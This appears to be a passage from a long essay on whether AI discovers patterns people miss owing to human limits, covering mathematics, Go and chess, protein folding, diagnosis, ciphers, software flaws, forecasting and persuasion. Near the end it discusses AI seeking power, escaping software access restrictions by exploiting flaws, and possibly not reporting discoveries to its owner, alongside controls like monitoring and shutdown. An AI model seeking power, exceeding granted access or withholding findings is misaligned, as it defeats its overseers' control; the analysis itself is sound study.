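Another Millennium problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It asks whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a flow can blow up if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, proved the stronger result that this can happen without any outside force. They also had a great deal of help from AI.

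Navier–Stokes was a hard problem for AI as well as for people. According to Live Science, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked on it for 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, equal to eleven careers of 80,000 hours each and almost 300,000 times the three hours that an average result in the October release took.

An agent's hour and a person's hour are not equal, however. The agent's is worth more in that an agent can read and write much faster and starts work fully trained, while a mathematician spends a good part of a career learning. But agents with the same training are likely to have many of the same ideas, while eleven mathematicians would each have had a different education. The hours of a career also come one after another, so a mathematician can spend a year getting used to an idea and the next ten building on it. No line of thought in OpenAI's run could continue for longer than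 88 hours.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that 100 times as many researchers make research only about 30 times as fast, which gives a rough idea of how much efficiency is lost by working in parallel. Since 10,000 is 100 times 100, the same rule would make 10,000 agents 30 × 30 = 900 times as fast as one. Their 88 hours would then equal about 79,000 hours of a single agent's work, or one career instead of eleven. The estimate was meant for research as a whole, so it may overstate or understate the loss for a team working on one proof.

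People also disagree more about who deserves credit for the proof than about the mathematics. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on a rival proof, and *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Buckmaster posted about their progress only hours before OpenAI's announcement. Their work built on a programme that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster told Live Science that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

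Who is right affects what we can conclude from the proof about human limits. If OpenAI got the method from Buckmaster and Alpöge, people had found the promising approach and the agents mainly did the work of completing it. If the agents found the method independently, they did more of the creative work, but a human team was still close behind. In either case, lack of time best explains why mathematicians had not finished the proof, since they were already making progress. Nobody knows how long they would have taken without AI.

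### Problems that remain open

Several Millennium problems were still open in late November 2026. They include P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, on which OpenAI has published partial results. It is unclear why neither people nor AI has solved them. The proofs may need far more searching, or ideas that neither people nor machines have had, and some of the conjectures may be false.

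The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture is about elliptic curves, which have equations such as *y*² = *x*³ + 17. Two solutions to this equation are (−2, 3) and (2, 5). A straight line through those two points meets the curve again at (¼, 33/8), another solution in fractions. Repeating steps like this produces every fractional solution from the first two. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others in this way, apart from a finite number of special ones. This curve has rank 2.

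Mathematicians have long competed to find curves of higher rank. In 2006, Noam Elkies found one with a rank of at least 28, and the record rose only to 29 over the next 18 years. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised it to at least 32, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. The searches used a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006, so people had the main idea for two decades without taking it this far. This again suggests that they lacked time or computing power more than the ability to hold enough in mind. The searches have not settled whether ranks have an upper limit, because finding a curve of one rank cannot show whether a curve of higher rank exists.

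## What AI has found in games, biology, medicine, ciphers and software

People have learned little so far from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but they can rely on the result. Board games are a better test of whether people can learn from what a machine finds, because professionals keep playing afterwards and leave a record of every move.

### Go and chess

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a game in which two players place stones on a board to surround territory. AlphaGo first learned from human games, but later programs learned entirely by playing against themselves.

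Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used one of these later programs, KataGo, to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the best move it could find and after the move the player chose. The grade was 100 minus the difference between the two estimates, in percentage points. If the best move gave a 55 per cent chance and the player's move gave 52, the grade was 97.

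The grades of professional Go players' moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart earlier from sequences that other professionals had played. Before AlphaGo, the move that broke with precedent scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for player and stage of the game, so professionals had some reason to stick to tradition. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.1 points, because these new moves had improved by 1.1 points and the others by 0.6.

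Players could have achieved some of this by memorising the programs' moves, but probably not all of it. Grades rose even among the moves that differed from KataGo's choice, which were about 60 per cent of the total. They also rose for moves 21 to 50, and by move 21 almost every game had diverged from all recorded sequences. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) suggests that players benefited from seeing the programs' reasoning.

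Many professionals now train with programs like KataGo, and it may give better grades to those who have picked up its style. Researchers also trained another program to look for KataGo's weaknesses, and found that it misjudges certain large rings of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this weakness and beat KataGo without a computer's help. Such positions are rare in professional games, so they probably had little effect on the grades.

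DeepMind's AlphaZero played 44 million chess games against itself in nine hours. Someone who played ten games a day would need about 240 careers of 50 years to play as many. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find what AlphaZero had learned that people had not. They looked for patterns of activity in its network underlying its plans, kept those that seemed absent from human games and that another program could learn from examples, and turned them into puzzles.

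Four of the world's top grandmasters attempted one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted a new set on the same ideas. In total, they chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards. One grandmaster improved from none to five out of twelve, while another improved only from six to seven out of sixteen. No comparison group practised without seeing the solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before studying the solutions but missed a related one afterwards, so at least one idea was not successfully taught.

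In one puzzle, the natural move puts a white bishop on a good square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further, to where a black pawn can attack it, and then retreats to the good square. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around the black king, so the detour is useful even though it seems to waste a move. In one continuation, this weakness lets White sacrifice the queen four moves later and still gain an advantage. The grandmaster already knew that a bishop could provoke a weakness like this, but had not seen what it made possible in this position.

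Schut and colleagues suspect that people miss chess ideas like AlphaZero's because they rely on general principles, such as bringing the king to safety early. AlphaZero learned for itself when each consideration matters. Players need principles because they can't examine enough continuations to do without them, so human limits probably contributed indirectly, even though professionals could have tried the moves. Once AlphaZero had done the searching, grandmasters could grasp the ideas at least in part.

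### The shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred of them, that folds into a shape. What the protein does depends largely on that shape. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape can take months or years. In a blind contest in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. By 2022, DeepMind had published about 200 million predictions. Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

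Towell uses AlphaFold as his main evidence that tools can't make up for a small working memory. He argues that thousands of amino acids influence one another at once, in ways nobody can break down into small groups and put back together. But researchers had made progress before AlphaFold by studying pairs of amino acids.

Their method starts with versions of the same protein from many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded shape, a mutation in one often requires a mutation in the other for the protein to keep working. Positions that vary together are therefore likely to be in contact. But if A touches B and B touches C, A and C may also vary together without touching. Around 2010, researchers learned to separate direct from indirect relations using the same kind of pairwise model that Schneidman and colleagues had used for the retina. The contacts it identified were enough to reconstruct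 the rough shapes of some proteins.

As with the retina, there are far too many pairs for a person to combine mentally, but each piece of evidence concerns only two positions. AlphaFold keeps a table with an entry for every pair and repeatedly adjusts the entries using three positions at a time, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. Much of the pattern therefore seems to have a low interaction order, although AlphaFold combines the evidence in complicated ways that could include larger interactions.

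Missing data also held people back. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured and deposited in a public database since 1971. Even if measuring each one took one person only a month, the total would be about 14,000 years of work. AlphaFold also needs related sequences to compare, and Jumper and colleagues reported in 2021 that its accuracy fell substantially when it had fewer than about 30. Even a mind with unlimited working memory could not have learned the pattern this way in 1971, because most of the examples did not exist.

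Although nobody can work out a protein's shape by eye, biologists can use the shapes AlphaFold predicts. They can look for places where a drug might attach, and can check a predicted shape in a laboratory.

### What doctors overlook

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. Given a photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network could tell which was which about 97 per cent of the time. Eye doctors had examined such photographs for decades without learning to do this.

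Doctors had little reason to learn to tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, because they normally know it already. Sotala explains that people develop reliable intuition only with repeated practice and clear feedback. Most of us get both with faces, and can usually tell a man's from a woman's without being able to say how. Nobody had practised on retinas, though it would not have taken a lifetime. Studying one photograph from each of Poplin's patients for ten seconds would take under 800 hours.

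In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari and colleagues later found that people could learn some of the pattern. They studied which features of the photographs influenced a similar network. Among other differences, the blood vessels visible in men's retinas were longer and had more branches on average than those in women's. Ophthalmologists at first did no better than chance at telling the sexes apart, but did significantly better after learning what to look for. This makes it more likely that people had missed the pattern because they hadn't looked for it than because their working memory was too limited.

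Neglect is a less likely explanation when doctors are already trying to diagnose a patient. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the results come in. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right in 36 per cent with access to textbooks and online references, and in 22 per cent without it.

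Microsoft explained an earlier version's success by saying that a doctor has to choose between a generalist's breadth and a specialist's depth, but "AI doesn't face the trade-off" (quoted in Ticong, 2025, *Microsoft’s Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics*). This is the burden of knowledge applied to medicine. A short career also limits how many diseases a doctor can learn from experience. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a doctor who treats 20,000 different people has about an 82 per cent chance of never seeing a case.

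If doctors lacked only stored facts, references should have closed most of the 61-percentage-point gap between them and MAI-DxO, but they closed only 14 points. However, a textbook is most useful to a doctor who already suspects the right disease, while a model's knowledge can influence its first guess. On more typical emergency cases, where breadth of knowledge should matter less, MAI-DxO's lead was smaller but still 33 points (80 per cent to 47). Breadth therefore probably explains some but not all of the difference.

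A single doctor is also a poor measure of what people can diagnose together. Hospitals often refer very hard cases to specialists or teams, and neither took part. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) complained in *AI vs doctors* that the 21 physicians in the earlier test could not use references or ask colleagues. The new study dealt with the objection about references but not the one about colleagues.

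A case in the *Science* paper suggests that knowledge may not be enough to reach a diagnosis. DoNews's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a patient who had weak legs, kept falling, bruised easily, and had bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5, working alone, focused on nerve disorders and never found the cause. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to the patient's earlier stomach surgery and low-fruit diet. It suggested scurvy, a vitamin C deficiency, and a blood test confirmed it.

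GPT-5 had certainly read about scurvy, but it settled on the wrong kind of explanation and gave too little weight to the clues that didn't fit. MAI-DxO has one model play five doctors, one of whom is assigned to challenge the others when they agree too soon. A human team could do the same. The essential clues would also fit in a person's working memory, so the hard part was deciding which of the patient's many symptoms and circumstances belonged together.

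Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from the underlying model rather than this division of roles. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6 per cent of cases correctly on its own and 85.5 per cent as part of MAI-DxO. The system raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies.

Sometimes a patient's file already contains the information doctors need to explain the symptoms. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient who got worse after treatment for a blood clot in the lungs. The doctors suspected that the medication wasn't working. An AI model read the records and suggested that the patient's history of lupus, an immune disorder that can inflame the heart, might explain the decline, and it was right. A doctor with time to read the whole file could have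 made the same connection.

Doctors can usually act on a diagnosis once someone suggests it, because they know how to test for the disease and treat it. How much patients would gain is less certain, because MAI-DxO worked on simulated cases. Microsoft plans to test it on real patients at a Boston hospital.

### Old ciphers

In 1809, one of Napoleon's generals, Marmont, received a coded letter about the positions of French and allied troops. Nobody fully read it after that until the engineer Carter Church gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a blurry reproduction from a 1969 journal. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), the model both transcribed the symbols and broke the code, tasks that different specialists usually handle.

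Church needed to know very little about codes or the period. He told AFP that AI mostly brings "persistence" (The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, 2026). Without digital tools, the job might have taken weeks, and historians usually have more important things to do. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people using AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

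A simple cipher, in which each letter of the alphabet stands for another, has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. A computer testing a million a second would need 13 trillion years to try them all, yet people solve such ciphers as newspaper puzzles, because a partly correct key makes parts of the message readable. This helps explain why persistence works on ciphers. With the stairwell light, by contrast, knowing some of the switches is no help. Many historical ciphers are harder because they also have symbols for syllables or whole words, but a good guess about one symbol can still make the next easier to guess.

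Such a cipher is impossible for any mind to solve only when there is too little text. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed how to estimate the length at which only one sensible solution remains. For an English message in a simple letter-for-letter cipher, that length is roughly 28 letters. With far fewer letters, several messages may fit equally well. Tomokiyo similarly expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data to help an AI.

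Solutions to short ciphers are also hard to verify. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, reported that Claude had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, and saw this as typical of AI's strength at searching and testing. The cipher is only two lines long, and a commenter on his post linked to a claimed refutation.

The same article in The Straits Times describes larger projects that people clearly lack the time to do. One is transcribing ten million pages of Hebrew manuscripts, which would take one person more than 800 years of full-time work at ten minutes a page. Researchers hope that a searchable collection will reveal connections between people, places and ideas, much as software has looked for links between medical papers. The main obstacle to reading the Herculaneum scrolls, however, was that the eruption of Vesuvius had turned them to charcoal and opening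 them risked destroying them. Reading them therefore required X-ray scans as well as AI to find the ink.

### Flaws in software

Programmers have also begun to use AI to search for security flaws, mistakes that could let an intruder misuse a program. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that organisations that catalogue these flaws had recorded more than 100,000 in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck says researchers found most of them with AI's help.

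The pace may have increased during the year. Olivier (2026), in *L'IA débusque deux fois plus de failles de sécurité que l'an dernier*, reported 45,207 new entries in the main US database by the start of August. If the two counts are comparable, the average rose from about 6,400 a month to about 16,000. Software makers are using AI to search their own products for flaws. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in July, up from 309 a year earlier.

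Some of the increase may come from new mistakes, because programmers now use AI to write a great deal of new code, and some from software makers reporting minor flaws that they once fixed quietly. But old flaws survive largely because there are too few people to read the code. The core of the Linux operating system has about 40 million lines of code. A careful reviewer who covers 200 lines an hour would need 100 years of full-time work to read it once, by which time other programmers would have rewritten most of it.

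A person who reads a program one part at a time can't see some of its flaws. For example, one part may assume that another has already checked a piece of data, while the other leaves the checking to the first. Each looks reasonable alone. A program with 10,000 parts has about 50 million pairs, and checking each pair for one minute would take a person more than 400 years of full-time work. Finding the flaw requires comparing only two parts, so the difficulty, as with fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, is knowing which two to compare.

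Flaws that appear only when many parts of a program are in a particular state would be better evidence that working memory limits what programmers find, but the totals don't separate them from simpler flaws. Programmers can usually understand and fix a flaw once someone points it out, although new reports are arriving faster than many of them can handle.

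## How much finding missed patterns could achieve

Someone who knows about a flaw in a program can repair it or use it to break in. Many patterns give nobody that kind of control, and some that look useful in old data fail as soon as people act on them. Premise 5, that a mind without human limits would gain large practical advantages from the patterns it found, therefore needs its own evidence. Much of that evidence concerns prediction, because a plan depends on what the planner expects to happen.

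### How far ahead anyone can see

In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow until they ruin any forecast. Suppose the error doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error is about a thousand times its original size. That takes ten days, because ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten days, and a millionfold improvement would extend it by about twenty.

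*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives an example that needs only a pocket calculator. An object starts 0.5 metres from a mark, and every second its new position is the square of its old position, minus 1.9. It moves to −1.65, then to 0.82, then to −1.22, and keeps jumping without ever repeating. If the measured starting position is off by a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom, the prediction fails after 49 seconds. If the measurement is a million times more accurate, the prediction fails after 74 seconds.

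The same paper cites research concluding that local weather forecasts will never be possible beyond 15 or 16 days, however much data forecasters collect. Small errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones, so each improvement in measurement extends forecasts by less than the last.

Even without chaos, the available data may not settle an outcome, which leaves some error that no forecaster can remove using that data. Suppose all the available information gives a candidate a 70 per cent chance of winning an election. The best possible forecast is then 70 per cent, and its Brier score averages 0.42, where lower is better. A forecast of 60 per cent averages 0.44, and it would take more than 300 such questions to tell the two forecasters apart reliably. To average below 0.42, a forecaster would need new information, such as a private poll.

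Lawrence concludes that because uncertainty grows, any being's intelligence must have a limit. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but replies that people may not be close to them. Mellers and colleagues described a forecasting tournament in which the best amateurs beat professional intelligence analysts who could read classified information, even though the amateurs had no special knowledge of most topics. The analysts were therefore not at the limits of prediction, though the best amateurs may have been.

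For some questions, finding patterns that people miss would probably improve predictions very little. Sotala quotes a thought experiment in which Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would have been very different, but nobody could have known in advance, so a larger working memory would not have helped a forecaster in 1870.

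Uncertainty matters less when the same kind of decision comes up many times. Kahneman and Klein count poker as very uncertain, but good players still win in the long run. Someone with a 51 per cent chance of winning each even-money bet has about a 98 per cent chance of being ahead after 10,000 bets. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* expects superintelligent machines to predict only slightly better than people, but concedes that a slight lead can be worth a great deal. A trader who sees five seconds further ahead than everyone else can dominate a market. A slight lead is worth less in a war, because each war is fought only once.

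### The forecasting prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction based on irreducible error, the error that no forecaster can remove. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that people already forecast geopolitical events about as well as anyone can. They therefore expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools. They acknowledged that it was unclear how much to allow for minor human failings, such as overconfidence or underconfidence.

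The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems, or bots, compete with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score against the professionals in each season, where zero would mean the two did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
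| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams had been equally good, chance would have produced a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94 per cent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the close result depended on using only the ten best.

Other comparisons give similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from the best human forecasters. But the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, so it has to estimate how those people would do on newer questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his earlier view that language models couldn't compete with the best people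 on political questions, although he now works with a company that sells AI forecasts.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, reasonably objects that an AI can match good forecasts by repeating the market's opinion, without having found anything people missed. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It isn't clear how far this applies to the newer systems.

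The prediction about forecasting has held so far, but only barely. The bots' scores are consistent both with people already being at the limit of forecasting accuracy and with bots being about to overtake them. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* said the evidence should be decisive within two years.

AI may do better where people aren't trying to be as accurate as possible. In *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, Roberts (2026) compared a startup's forecasts of company earnings with Wall Street's estimates, and the AI won 40 times out of 50. But companies often encourage analysts to publish estimates that the companies can beat, so a forecaster could win many of these contests by guessing a little higher.

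Planning also requires forecasts of what would happen if someone took a particular action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of how cutting police funding would affect crime. AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary forecasting questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still behind the best people.

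A larger capacity might eventually help separate the effect of a policy from everything else that was going on. A forecaster could estimate the outcome for every combination of the relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, and Alexander thinks it would be crazy to ask people for that many estimates but feasible to ask an AI. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has yet studied how well it works.

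### Persuading people against their interests

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest. They specified actions against people's own interest because many experiments ask people only whether they agree with something or will give a small bonus to charity, which people often do anyway.

AI has become good at changing opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included elite debaters, who had cash incentives and time to prepare. The AI changed people's views more, and it raised nearly three times as much in real donations. After about eight more hours of coaching, the debaters matched the AI when the researchers limited its speed and message length. The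 AI's advantage therefore seems to have come largely from writing more and faster, and less from noticing something about people that the debaters had missed.

How much AI changes people's opinions is also a poor predictor of how much it changes what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people in which AI persuaded some of them to sign real petitions and donate money. Its effects on attitudes were not correlated with its effects on behaviour. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) found that people trusted advice from AI more than advice from other people, but their donations were the same with either kind of advice or none.

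Two other experiments come closer to testing self-interest. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes a choice between two investment funds, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people who chose the better one fell from 64 to 34 per cent. Telling them that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference. But these people probably believed they were choosing the better fund, and misleading someone about their interests is easier than persuading them to accept a known loss. The figures also don't show whether a human salesperson could have done the same.

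The other experiment did compare AI with people. Prada (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*, reports that in a simulated scam, participants trusted a chatbot more than a human and were more likely to do what it asked. This is the most direct evidence against the prediction, which seems less likely to hold for persuasion than for forecasting.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that AI has the same advantage in persuasion outside the lab, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks real influence may be harder to achieve. For instance, people in an experiment have agreed to a conversation, while voters and customers can ignore a message.

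### Whether good ideas run out

Even if better prediction is possible, a machine might soon use up the discoveries that are easy for it. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond with ever fewer easy fish, as part of an argument against the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself until it far exceeds people. Thorstad cites estimates that an inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Bloom's findings also suggest that research has become less productive.

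Thorstad adds that even a slow decline matters if it continues long enough. Suppose each round of improvement achieves 10 per cent less than the one before. After twenty rounds, a new round achieves only about 12 per cent of what the first did, and all the rounds together can never achieve more than ten times what the first did. But he grants that diminishing returns may not be a serious problem for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Premise 5 may not require research that goes further than this.

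He also argues that huge increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, while computers' ratings at chess and Go rose roughly in a straight line. If memory works the same way, a mind with a million times more of it might be only somewhat better. But chess ratings are a misleading measure here, because each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. When a rating rises in a straight line, those odds grow exponentially.

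*Limits of the Technological Singularity* tries to avoid this problem by evaluating moves instead of ratings. It describes a test in which the chess program Stockfish chose moves in 100 positions after searches of different lengths. Stockfish was no more likely to find one of the best moves after examining about a billion continuations than after about eight million. The number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the number of moves ahead, so a much longer search reaches only a little further.

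The researchers defined the best moves as those that Stockfish preferred after a four-hour search, so the test could not reveal a good move that Stockfish undervalued. AlphaZero, which learned to evaluate positions differently, beat Stockfish easily. Searching harder with one method may therefore help very little even when a better method would help a lot.

### What thinking can't replace

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. His Technium essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading everything ever published and thinking about it, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that new knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and that societies have good reason to limit how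 fast these can grow. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads are dangerous.

Finding a pattern can reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose one of 1,000 chemicals would make a good drug. Testing them in a random order takes about 500 tests on average. If someone finds a pattern that reliably places the right chemical among the 20 most promising, the search takes about 10 tests on average. Each test still takes as long as before, so how much faster the research goes depends on what share of its time went into tests that the pattern makes unnecessary.

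Patterns can also fail outside the data in which someone found them. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which predicts sepsis only because the doctor already suspects it. A mind that can search for more patterns will also find more misleading patterns like this one, and some will fail only when people try to use them.

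Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* suggests that a superintelligent AI could speed up AI research by a factor of three or a factor of a thousand. The gain is small if progress mostly comes from routine work that produces the information needed for the next step, but very large if researchers often overlook breakthroughs they could have found in their existing data. People have overlooked such ideas before. The results of natural selection are everywhere, so many people before Darwin had the chance to think of his theory. It is therefore plausible that important ideas can still be found in existing data, but we can't tell from this how many.

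### Used up once or renewed

Some easily found patterns disappear once people use them. Astral Codex Ten describes a founder whose AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months by betting on the prediction market Kalshi. At that rate, he would have had more than $100 billion after another seven months, but he didn't expect this because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and other people were arriving with similar AIs. Bets like his move the price towards the right value, which removes the pattern that made them profitable.

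Discoveries make new ones possible. Suppose a machine can easily make 1,000 discoveries, and each discovery leads on average to *r* more that are equally easy for it. If *r* is less than 1, the total is 1,000/(1 − *r*), which is 2,000 discoveries when *r* is 0.5 and 10,000 when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the discoveries never run out.

Nobody knows the value of *r* for research as a whole, and it surely differs between fields. For the Kalshi trader it was close to zero. In mathematics, each proof gives later mathematicians something to build on, though the next problem may be much harder. AlphaFold's predicted protein shapes have given biologists millions of new starting points, but following one up may take months in a laboratory. So a field can keep producing discoveries slowly for a very long time.

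The stock of easy problems can also grow because models improve. OpenAI's October model made progress on a larger share of its problems than Google's model did on the Erdős problems earlier in 2026. One set may have been harder than the other, but some problems that were hard for one year's models were clearly easy for the next year's. Thorstad is right that using up the easy problems slows any researcher of fixed ability. How much it slows AI depends on how fast models improve compared with how fast the remaining problems get harder.

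### From capability to power

Carlsmith's 2021 report describes one route from cognitive advantage to power. He considers systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power today, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion. The systems must also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would let them do. Since power is useful for almost any goal, a system that meets these conditions and wants something people don't want may have a reason to seek it. Finding patterns would help a system outperform people at these tasks, but a program that found millions of patterns and made no plans would not fit this route.

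Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become more capable indefinitely, but think people can stop it from gaining dangerous power. An organisation can, for example, give each system access only to what its task requires, monitor what it does, or install a mechanism that shuts it down automatically. An AI that discovers how to beat the stock market can't make money from it without a trading account.

Carlsmith would agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that ability alone isn't power. They disagree mainly about whether people will withhold power from capable AI systems. Carlsmith thinks there will be strong incentives to use these systems even when their developers can't be sure of controlling them. Narayanan and Kapoor think poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. They note that Waymo, the most careful of the companies developing self-driving cars, has also been the most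 successful. But their analysis explicitly leaves out military AI, where a rival's progress may put much more pressure on people to hand over control.

Discovery is also harder to separate from power for some patterns than for others. Organisations restrict an AI's access mainly with software, and an AI that finds a flaw in that software can gain access that nobody meant to give it.

People might use their own AI to make the same discoveries first, which would prevent a machine from gaining an advantage. This seems likely when many people have equally good systems, as the Kalshi trader found. Alexander estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, so any lead in that field is short. A developer with a much better unreleased model could have a longer lead. The outcome also depends on whether the AI that makes a discovery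 reports it. If it does, its owner gets the advantage first and may not share it.

### When finding outruns fixing

Software flaws show that discovering something first may not be enough. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 per cent of the total were marked as fixed. Some of the others may have been repaired without an update to the ledger, but the gap is so large that this probably doesn't explain most of them.

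Fixing a software flaw takes different work from finding it. A maintainer has to confirm that the report is right, change the code without breaking anything that depends on it, and persuade users to install the new version. If a team can fix 50 flaws a week and receives 200 reports, its backlog grows by 150 a week. If an AI doubles the reports to 400, the backlog grows by 350. AI can also help write the fixes, but maintainers still have to decide which ones to trust.

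Attackers also need fewer discoveries than defenders. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the defenders find and fix 95. An attacker whose AI finds 10 of the original 100 at random has about a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one that hasn't been fixed. The defenders do better if both sides find the easiest flaws first, because the attacker's ten are then likely to be among those already fixed. Even so, people using AI can make almost every discovery a hostile machine would make and still be at risk from the few they miss or haven't had time to deal with.

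### Why daily life has changed so little

By the time AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture in 2026, Noah Smith thought that superintelligence had in some sense arrived. But as he wrote in Noahpinion, most people still drove to work, sat at a computer and collected a paycheck. Productivity growth was fairly strong but not remarkable, and few people had lost their jobs.

Smith considers two explanations. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks, including the way institutions make decisions. The other, which Smith suggested a year before Chollet did, is that intelligence has diminishing returns. People may already be about as good as possible at some tasks, such as recommending a film or choosing where to have lunch, because the available information limits how good an answer can be.

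A third possibility is that any benefits will be delayed. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners benefited only after they rearranged their buildings and reorganised the work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. People use it much more now, but companies may not have finished reorganising around it.

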